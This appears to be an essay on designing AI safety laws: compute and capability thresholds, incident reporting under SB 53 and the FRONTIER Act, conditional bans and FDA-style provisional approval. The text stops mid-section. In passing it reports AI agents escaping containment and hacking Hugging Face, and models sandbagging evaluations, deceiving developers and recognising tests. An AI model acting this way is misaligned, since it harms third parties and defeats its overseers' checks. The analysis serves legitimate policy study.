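The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is lower but less decisive, because a model that crosses it is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the top tier if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

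### Compute, money and tested abilities

SB 53 lists some qualities of a good definition. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Compute does well on the first two, because a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance, but badly on the third, because companies usually keep the figures secret. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

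Revenue and spending are easier to check, since large companies already keep audited accounts. A revenue threshold also protects start-ups. But revenue measures commercial success, and a developer that gives its models away may have very little revenue. Development spending is closer to what legislators want to measure. Michigan's House Bill 4668 relies on spending alone and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

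The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, combines all three measures. A developer above the compute threshold enters the second tier only if it had revenue above $50 million over the preceding 36 months and also spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory with $10 billion from investors but no product or revenue would stay in the lowest tier, whatever its models could do.

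Testing for dangerous abilities is the most direct approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons abilities in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, with and without the model. The testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

Such results can be inconclusive. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 10% to 25%, but with groups this small, the difference is not statistically significant and could be due to chance. A law that imposes a duty when a model has a dangerous ability should therefore say what happens when the result is unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons.

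Developers will probably face this doubt more often. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, says that companies justify releases partly by citing an upper limit on the risk, and warns that they are running out of tests that can establish one. A test that every new model passes can't show that a dangerous ability is missing. A model may also underperform on purpose, which auditors have missed before. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has said that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role policymakers expect.

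Tests also come too late to trigger rules about training, because a model has to be trained before it can be tested. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set their legal threshold by compute and require developers to choose and publish their own capability thresholds.

### The state laws and the federal bill

New York and Illinois have followed California with laws of their own. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

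New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 report in The Paypers, a trade news site. California allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time as New York's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

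Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four other members on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The House referred it to committee the same day. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind, and lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill targets.

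| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Second tier | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months |
| Third tier | None | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
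| Normal time to report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can move the line | The legislature | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

The definition of an incident can matter as much as the compute threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. But even above that threshold, a developer has to report losing control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows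 a materially higher catastrophic risk. The incident might therefore not have been reportable even with a lower compute threshold.

The same incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents may not be. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53.

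### How the compute line has aged

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. One worry since then has been that fixed thresholds would cover too many models as computing became cheaper. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also estimated that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

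The compute threshold may also cover too few models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, says that some of these models used considerably less and that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

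If Anthropic has trained a model above SB 53's threshold, it is a frontier developer under the law, but the duties attached to individual models don't cover its models below the threshold. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the report required by the law when it releases those models. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but does not require it.

A short calculation shows how quickly this gap can open. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year, which is roughly what Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025. If an ability takes C operations to reach today, then after t years it takes

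C(t) = C / 6^t

An ability that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. By then, a model with that ability would fall below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, however, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

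The real rate will vary between developers. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. A small developer may not get the full sixfold gain, so it will probably take longer than the formula predicts to match today's best models on a modest budget.

Reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning have further weakened the link between compute and ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began at about the time developers turned to these methods. Reasoning models also use more compute while they answer, which a threshold based on training compute does not count.

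Anthropic's figures suggest that capability can rise with little change in pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers refine it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, so the comparisons are rough. Kaplan published the figures in reply to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits based partly on loss, which each company would cross only after making enough progress in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning,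 which has its own alignment risks. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by counting both kinds of training.

Updating the threshold is hard because legislators may want it for two purposes. A threshold meant to cover whichever developers are at the frontier should rise as the largest training runs grow, but one meant to cover models with dangerous abilities should fall as those abilities take less compute to reach. SB 53 mostly follows the first approach. It requires a state department to recommend changes that keep the definition on models "at the frontier", although the legislature also found that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

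The FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. But the bill would allow the official only to raise the thresholds. If efficiency improved sixfold, the official would need to lower them to meet the bill's requirements but would have no authority to do so.

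### Compute as a first filter

There is still a good case for keeping compute thresholds, provided the law doesn't treat compute as a measure of danger. A regulator can't run a weapons simulation on every model, and most developers never come near 10^25 operations. A compute threshold excludes them at almost no expense, and a company planning a large run knows in advance that it will be covered. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) accepts that crossing a threshold seldom makes a model fundamentally different and that compute thresholds can become obsolete. It defends them anyway because they keep rules proportionate, and points out that governments draw lines through continuous quantities in other fields.

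The threshold for initial screening should be lower than the threshold for serious duties, because a developer whose harmless model is screened loses only a little time notifying the regulator and running some tests, while a dangerous model that isn't screened might never be examined by anyone outside the company. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would catch about twice as many models as one of 10^26, which seems manageable if developers only have to notify the regulator about most of them. The forecast may also be too high if outsiders have overestimated other companies' training compute as they did Anthropic's.

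Some dangerous models will fall below any compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 would not cover the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models. The EU handles this better because the Commission can extend its rules to a model based on its capabilities. American legislators could create the same power. They could also require developers to report their compute to the regulator in confidence, which would make the threshold enforceable without publishing trade secrets.

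### If-then commitments

Developers used capability triggers before legislators did. In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, it will apply certain safeguards before going further. Open Philanthropy notes that such promises suit people with very different expectations about AI, and that 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Those companies committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard was good enough.

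Anthropic had similarly promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the required protections in place. Anthropic gave up little by making this promise, because no model was close to the higher thresholds at the time.

The later versions are more flexible. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 still called for halting development of a model at the "critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. But it allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

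In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced the company's promise to pause on its own with a promise to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that a single developer might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

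OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's revision rest on much the same argument, that a careful developer who stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones. That could well be true, but one would expect the same argument from a company that had found its promise burdensome, and an outsider has no good way to tell the difference. The important point for a legislator is that both companies loosened their promises as their models grew more capable and the missing safeguards began to matter.

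### When a model crosses the line before the fix is ready

A statute can bind every developer at once, so none has to stop alone. But the existing statutes don't settle what happens when a safeguard is missing. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it reduces catastrophic risks, but sets no standard for how well its methods must work. The developer has to follow its framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose framework requires a safeguard that nobody has invented can therefore lawfully remove the requirement.

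This is partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks to inform later policies. Developers can meet a reporting duty even if alignment research fails. A developer's report may warn the public that a model is dangerous, but it does not make the model safer.

The FRONTIER Act would increase supervision. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organisations to judge whether the developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. A model could therefore pass even if no safeguard worked, as long as its expected benefits were large enough. The government could order a developer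 to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would lapse unless officials renewed it.

Suppose Congress wanted something stricter: "A developer whose model can help a novice make a biological weapon must prevent that help before releasing the model." This rule is sensible if the safeguard works and an examiner can confirm it. If the safeguard blocks 95% of attempts, the rule leaves unclear whether that is enough. If developers have a good safeguard but nobody can verify it, the regulator must either trust them or keep a safe model off the market. If the safeguard fails, the rule becomes a ban on the day the model gains the ability. Developers may have had no warning of when that would happen, whereas carmakers in 1970 knew they had until 1975 to cut emissions.

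A capability trigger responds to a rise in risk regardless of whether a fix is ready, and it can keep a duty in force after the fix arrives. Under SB 53, a developer that had completely solved the weapons problem would owe the same reports as one that had done nothing, and more developers could be in that position as more models crossed 10^26 training operations.

Drafters can reduce the problem by adding an earlier threshold as a warning. Developers would have to start building and testing the safeguard at the first threshold and use it at the second. The time between the two may be short, though. Suppose the second threshold takes ten times as much compute to reach as the first. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and developers also use four times as much compute each year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and they pass from one threshold to the other in about nine months. The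 law would then have to specify whether a developer without a working safeguard must stop at the second threshold, can continue only under outside controls, or can carry on as before. Developers will probably carry on if the law doesn't cover this case.

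## Rules that start or end when a safeguard is shown to work

A capability trigger can require a safeguard that nobody has invented yet. A safeguard trigger instead takes effect only when officials find that a safeguard or compliance tool works. Legislators can use it to start a duty once firms have the means to comply (a delayed duty) or to end a ban once someone shows that the activity is safe (a conditional ban). If officials never make that finding, the activity stays unregulated under a delayed duty and illegal under a conditional ban.

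### Waiting for an automated test

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose a delayed duty called an automatability trigger. The two generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, but both expect AI agents to take over much of the work of complying with rules, such as running safety tests, watching for incidents and filing reports. A rule that a small company can't afford to follow today might be cheap to follow in a few years, so a legislature could pass it now and have it take effect once the software is good enough.

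Their example is a bill that fines anyone who exports certain model weights without permission. It covers a model if the computing used to train it cost more than $10 million and if the model raises a non-expert's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%, or halves the cost. At present, finding out whether a model does this relies heavily on human experts, which a large developer can afford and a small one may not. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* therefore adds a clause that delays the bill until one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system exists that:

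- can tell whether the bill covers a model;
- wrongly flags no more than 1% of the models outside the bill, and misses no more than 1% of those inside it;
- is available to every regulated firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation;
- produces a summary that a person can easily check.

Under these illustrative figures, a firm that spent $10 million on training would pay at most a thousandth of that for the test. The clause is attractive because it limits the expense of a rule directly, whereas compute and revenue thresholds are meant to ensure that only rich firms bear it. O'Keefe and Frazier also think the clause would encourage companies to build the tool by signaling that there will be a market for it.

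The error rates would be workable, although they look strict. Suppose the tool examines 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. At the permitted limits, it would catch nearly all of the 10 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990. Half the flagged models would be harmless, but experts would need to check only about 20 models instead of 1,000.

Proving those rates is much harder. To be 95% confident that the tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an examiner would have to test it on 299 dangerous models and see it catch them all (0.99^299 is just under 5%). Nobody is likely to have 299 such models. Making them would be risky, and confirming that each one is dangerous would take the same expert testing that the tool is supposed to replace. If the clause allowed the tool to miss 5%, the examiner would need only 59. A legislator who sets a very low error rate out of caution may therefore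 prevent the law from ever starting.

O'Keefe and Frazier warn that their trigger may take effect too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools to test for them. They think the decision to use one depends on whether policymakers worry more about regulating too soon or too late. The sample clause has no fallback start date, so if no tool ever qualifies, exporting dangerous model weights stays legal under the bill indefinitely. Biological weapons are therefore an odd example, because nobody can recall weights after a release. The trigger would better suit a rule about paperwork or routine bias testing, where a few years' delay does less lasting damage.

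The incentives to build the tool are also weaker than the proposal suggests. The bill would regulate the developers best able to build it, and they can avoid the duty by not building it. An outside company could do so, but would have few customers until the Secretary approved a tool. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments promise to buy such tools in advance. A backstop date, when the duty would start even without an approved tool, would also help because developers would want a cheap one ready by then.

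Some duties can't be made conditional on automation. Software can't guard the door of a data centre, for example, or shorten a mandatory six-month wait before developers release a model's weights.

### The EU's conditional start date

The European Union considered a delayed duty of this kind in 2025, when the AI Act's high-risk duties were approaching but their technical standards were not ready. In November, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to start the duties only after the Commission had decided that enough support was available. Support could mean harmonised standards, the Commission's own guidelines or "common specifications", which are technical rules used when standards are missing. The duties would begin six months after that decision for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 12 months after it for systems inside regulated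 products. If the Commission made no decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The Commission argued that many countries had not yet set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act needed, and that starting on time without them or the standards could raise compliance costs so much that keeping the original date would not be justified. Its proposal set latest start dates for the duties but would have let them start earlier if the support was ready sooner. This condition would have had little effect, because a Commission decision could change the start date only if it came before 2 June 2027 for stand-alone systems or 2 August 2027 for products.

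Parliament and the Council of the EU dropped the condition and kept the two dates. The Council's announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service published as *Artificial Intelligence*, mainly stresses urgency, since the stand-alone duties were about to start on 2 August 2026. It also says the amending law as a whole brings "greater legal certainty", which fixed dates clearly do. Under the Commission's version, a firm selling hiring software in the summer of 2026 could not have known whether its duties would begin early in 2027 or at the end of that year, because that would have depended on an official decision with no precise test. The same law shortened the Commission's proposed grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three, so legislators were not simply trying to give firms more time.

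The disadvantage is that job applicants and borrowers must wait until the fixed date even if the standards are ready early. That now looks like a small loss. The EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the others. Unless the Commission had decided that guidelines were enough, the duties would probably have started close to the backstop dates anyway.

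Under both versions, if the standards never arrive, the duties still start on the fixed dates and firms have to comply without the standards, unless legislators postpone the duties again. The Commission did not compare its conditional start with a simple postponement in an impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical and saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But there was evidently an alternative to compare, since Parliament and the Council then chose another option.

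A delay can also exempt some systems after it ends. The European Commission explained in its proposal that once a firm has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The postponement for stand-alone systems lasts 16 months. A hiring system first sold in those months could stay exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and this discourages the maker from improving it.

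### California's ban on new nuclear plants

Conditional bans date back at least to 1976, when California barred new nuclear plants until its Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste, the intensely radioactive material left over from reactor fuel. The law was part of a package the legislature passed shortly before Californians voted that June on a stricter initiative against nuclear power, which they rejected.

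The condition was easier to meet than it sounds, because the law required only an approved and demonstrated disposal method, not a working site. But it also depended on a federal decision that neither the state nor the power companies controlled. In 1978 the Energy Commission concluded that it could not make the finding.

Two utilities challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The justices agreed that states could not regulate a plant's radiation hazards, but accepted that California's law had an economic purpose. If the waste had nowhere to go, storage could become very expensive or plants might have to shut down, and customers would pay. A state that passed a conditional ban on AI could need a similar argument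 if Congress reserved AI safety for the federal government.

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for a permanent repository for spent fuel. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010 after strong opposition from the state. Finland has built a deep repository for its own spent fuel, but Finnish approval doesn't satisfy a California law that requires approval by the United States. California's ban was still in force in 2025, when a bill in the state legislature proposed to exempt small modular reactors.

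The ban covered only new plants. California had exempted reactors already under way at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, so waste kept building up at both sites for decades. In 2022 legislators voted to keep Diablo Canyon open longer, mainly because they feared electricity shortages. They evidently thought the unsolved waste problem was tolerable at a plant they needed, though it was still grounds for banning new ones.

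It is hard to say how many plants California would have built without the law, because American utilities ordered almost no reactors after the late 1970s, even in states with no ban. But the condition clearly failed as a way of deciding when to reconsider nuclear power. Other states with similar bans didn't wait for a disposal site either. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016, and Illinois lifted its own for small reactors in 2023.

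### Wisconsin's "prove it first" mining law

Wisconsin had also tried a conditional ban, on mining sulphide ores, which contain metals such as copper and zinc. When miners expose the rock to air and water, it can produce sulphuric acid, which carries toxic metals into streams. In 1998, during a dispute over a proposed mine near Crandon, the state barred new permits for mining these ores until an applicant could point to a mine that had operated for at least ten years without polluting water through acid drainage or the release of heavy metals. The applicant also had to point to a mine, possibly the same one, that had been closed for at least ten years without such pollution. Any mine used as evidence had to be in the United States or Canada, in comparable rock.

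The law required a record that an inspector could examine, a much clearer condition than "safe". It also let the applicant look for the evidence, while a Californian power company could only wait for the federal government. The company behind the Crandon mine offered three examples, in California, Arizona and northern Canada. Opponents objected that a mine in the Arizona desert was a poor comparison for one in wet northern Wisconsin. The state never had to settle the dispute, because two Native American tribes, the Sokaogon Chippewa and the Forest County Potawatomi, bought the site in 2003 and ended the project.

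A condition based on a long record favours old methods. If a company had opened a mine in 1998 with a new way of containing acid, run it for ten years and then closed it, the mine could not have supplied both parts of the proof before 2018. Wisconsin repealed the law in December 2017, effective the following July. Supporters of the repeal argued that the law had become a permanent ban and that mining technology had improved. Opponents answered that if the technology was so much better, the industry should have been able to find a clean mine. Both arguments have some force, because twenty years without proof could mean that clean mining was impossible or that the test took too long for a clean mine to pass.

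After the repeal, mines in Wisconsin still had to meet the ordinary permit rules. By 2025 no company had opened a new sulphide mine there, which suggests the ban was not the only obstacle.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

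This sentence is a conditional ban, which its supporters intended as a public call rather than a draft statute. To make it law, a legislature would have to add most of the detail, including how many scientists make a consensus, in which fields, and how much doubt is compatible with "safely". It would also need a test that developers could apply before training, because they may not know that a model will be superintelligent until they have built it.

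Under Wisconsin's law, a mining company could look for evidence in other states and in Canada, which were still opening mines. But if a ban on superintelligence worked worldwide, there would be no comparable system to examine. Scientists would have to argue from theory and from weaker models. They might succeed if interpretability became very reliable, but a stronger model may behave differently from weaker ones, and some current models already recognise when they are being tested. A country that ignored the ban could provide a system to examine, but the ban is meant to prevent anyone from building one.

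Supporters can reply that this difficulty is a reason for the ban. If nobody can show that a system is safe without building it, and building it might kill everyone, then a ban that lasts for decades is working properly. They can add that the ban would leave existing AI alone, so society would keep most of the benefits it already has. California's law, by contrast, blocked a familiar technology that other states were using.

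That reply is strong if the chance of catastrophe is substantial. It is weaker as a defence of the condition itself, because legislators could make a ban that nobody expects to end permanent and remain free to repeal it. The wording matters most if alignment research succeeds but outsiders can't verify the result. Developers would then have a safe method but no way to produce a consensus. The longer the delay, the more reason they and their governments would have to break the ban, and the first to do so might not be the most careful. Public buy-in is a separate requirement, since the public could refuse even a system that every scientist trusted. A democracy can legitimately make that choice, but better safety research alone would then not meet the condition.

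### Limits tied to progress in monitoring

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a narrower agreement. Developers would set a limit on how capable their models may become and stay below it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set another limit and another milestone. The proposal combines a capability trigger, which stops development, with a safeguard trigger, which lets it resume.

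The limit would rest partly on perplexity, whose logarithm is the pretraining loss that developers track:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better prediction lowers the number, so the limit is a floor that models may not go below. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale. At the same time, he expects current auditing methods to become less effective and models to become more aware of being tested. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

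Developers divide text into tokens differently, so comparing their losses per token can mislead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 180, but the first divides it into 200 tokens and the second into 300. Their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6, so only the second would breach a floor of 0.7. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was easy and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

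Improvements made after pretraining are harder to allow for. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. Developers made nearly all of that period's progress in later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. A limit on pretraining in 2024 could therefore have allowed o3 while forbidding a less capable model with a slightly better pretraining result.

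Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed shared measures and published the company's own loss figures. He shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that other measures would have to make up for. One is that it would encourage more reinforcement learning. Another, as Lorica summarises it, is that developers could spend the pause finding better ways to train models.

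That second drawback affects how a conditional ban ends. Suppose training methods become six times as efficient each year, and developers take two years to reach the milestone. When the limit lifts, the same computing power will go 36 times as far as it did when the pause began. Developers could then make two years' progress quickly, just as they start relying on a new and little-tested monitoring method. Lifting the limit in small steps would help. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this stored-up progress an overhang and warn that someone could steal it during the pause. They would prefer to limit research on training methods as well.

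Larsen and colleagues add that a company could fake a bad score. A model that gave every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one, and Pachocki's essay doesn't name anyone to judge. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, because companies could improve a flawed standard once it existed and even a temporary limit would provide extra time.

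The more serious problem for a safeguard trigger is deciding when the milestone has been reached. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. A milestone such as a new monitoring method avoids part of this difficulty, because it requires only that a tool exist and perform well. But a developer in a hurry could call Anthropic's natural language autoencoder the successor that Pachocki has in mind, even though agents using it missed the hidden motive in most attempts. Without a required detection rate, companies could declare the milestone reached almost at once, but they might never meet a very demanding rate, and would then have to decide whether to keep a voluntary promise while their competitors caught up.

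### When the finding never comes

The table shows how a conditional ban and a delayed duty without a backstop date turn out in the four cases, assuming officials make the finding only when they have good evidence for it.

| Case | Delayed duty | Conditional ban |
|---|---|---|
| The fix works and can be verified | Starts after the finding | Ends after the finding |
| It works but cannot be verified | Never starts, though firms could comply | Never ends, though the activity could be safe |
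| It works in part | Starts only if the partial fix meets the set standard | Ends only if the partial fix meets the set standard |
| It fails | Never starts, and people stay unprotected | Never ends, and people stay protected |

The finding fails to come in two of these cases and may fail to come in a third, so drafters should treat its absence as a normal result. For an ordinary, steady harm, forecasting how soon the research will succeed helps them choose between the designs less than they might expect. Suppose an unregulated activity does harm worth 20 a year and brings benefits worth 50. Each year without a finding, a delayed duty allows the harm of 20 and a ban gives up the benefits of 50. The losses are 100 and 250 over five years, and 200 and 500 over ten, so the delayed duty results in a smaller loss however long the wait is. If the harm were 80 a year, the ban would always result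 in the smaller loss.

The length of the wait matters more when the harm is a single irreversible event. If an activity has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance is about 10% over ten years and about 40% over 50 years, which is roughly how long California has waited for a way to dispose of nuclear waste. A legislator who accepts a delayed duty because the risk seems small this year should ask whether the delay would still be acceptable if it lasted several decades.

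A backstop date fixes the worst fault of a delayed duty. Suppose a legislature writes the rule about testing for biological weapons abilities like this:

"This duty begins six months after the regulator finds that a reliable automated test is available, or on 1 January 2029, whichever is earlier. Until then, developers must test their models using the best methods they have and give the regulator the results."

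The duty starts as soon as a good test is available, or on the backstop date in 2029 if none is. Without a test, developers will have to pay for human experts, which will be hard on small firms but possible. The regulator also learns from the interim duty how well the existing tests work. A backstop date would be much less useful for a duty to detect hidden motives. Experts can't yet replace a missing detector, however much developers spend on them, so when the backstop date arrived, the duty would in practice become a ban.

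A backstop date doesn't suit a conditional ban on something that might be catastrophic, because the ban would end on that date even if nobody had shown the activity to be safe. The drafter can instead choose a condition that somebody can meet. Wisconsin's condition was better than California's in this respect, because an applicant could at least gather the evidence. For AI, the law could specify detection rates, the kinds of model an examiner must test and the number of misses allowed. It could also lift the ban for one type of system at a time, so that if a method works only on small models, the ban ends for those and stays in place for larger ones.

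Such a condition would also give developers a reason to pay for the research. A company that can't sell a model until a detector works will spend money on detectors if it believes that a working one will allow the sale. California's power companies had no such opportunity, because even a good disposal method would have needed approval from a federal government that was struggling to agree on where to put the waste.

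## Provisional approval with a duty to produce evidence

A conditional ban keeps a product off the market until the evidence is complete, although some of that evidence may come only from people using it. Provisional approval lets the company sell the product while it gathers the remaining evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs this way since 1992, which provides a long record of how often companies produce the missing evidence.

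### From early permission to a final answer

The FDA created accelerated approval in response to the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying before trials of new drugs could finish. Congress later put the procedure into statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, it works like this:

1. A company develops a drug for a serious or life-threatening condition. The FDA considers how severe and rare the condition is and whether other treatments exist.
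2. The company shows that the drug changes a surrogate endpoint, a measurement "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". For a cancer drug, the surrogate might be tumour size and the benefit a longer life.
3. The FDA approves the drug and sets conditions for a confirmatory trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date.
4. The company runs the trial, which measures the benefit itself.
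5. If the trial confirms the benefit, the drug gets ordinary approval. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the drug.

The company still needs substantial evidence that the drug affects the surrogate. The FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) explain that the extra uncertainty is about whether that effect predicts a clinical benefit.

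A surrogate must correlate with the outcome, and the treatment must also produce its benefit through the surrogate, as Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*. Yellow fingers are common among smokers and so correlate with lung cancer, but bleaching them doesn't prevent cancer. Some surrogates, such as LDL cholesterol for heart disease, have enough evidence to support ordinary approval, and accelerated approval is for the less certain ones.

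The gains can be large. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early approval of cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months each.

### How often the evidence arrives

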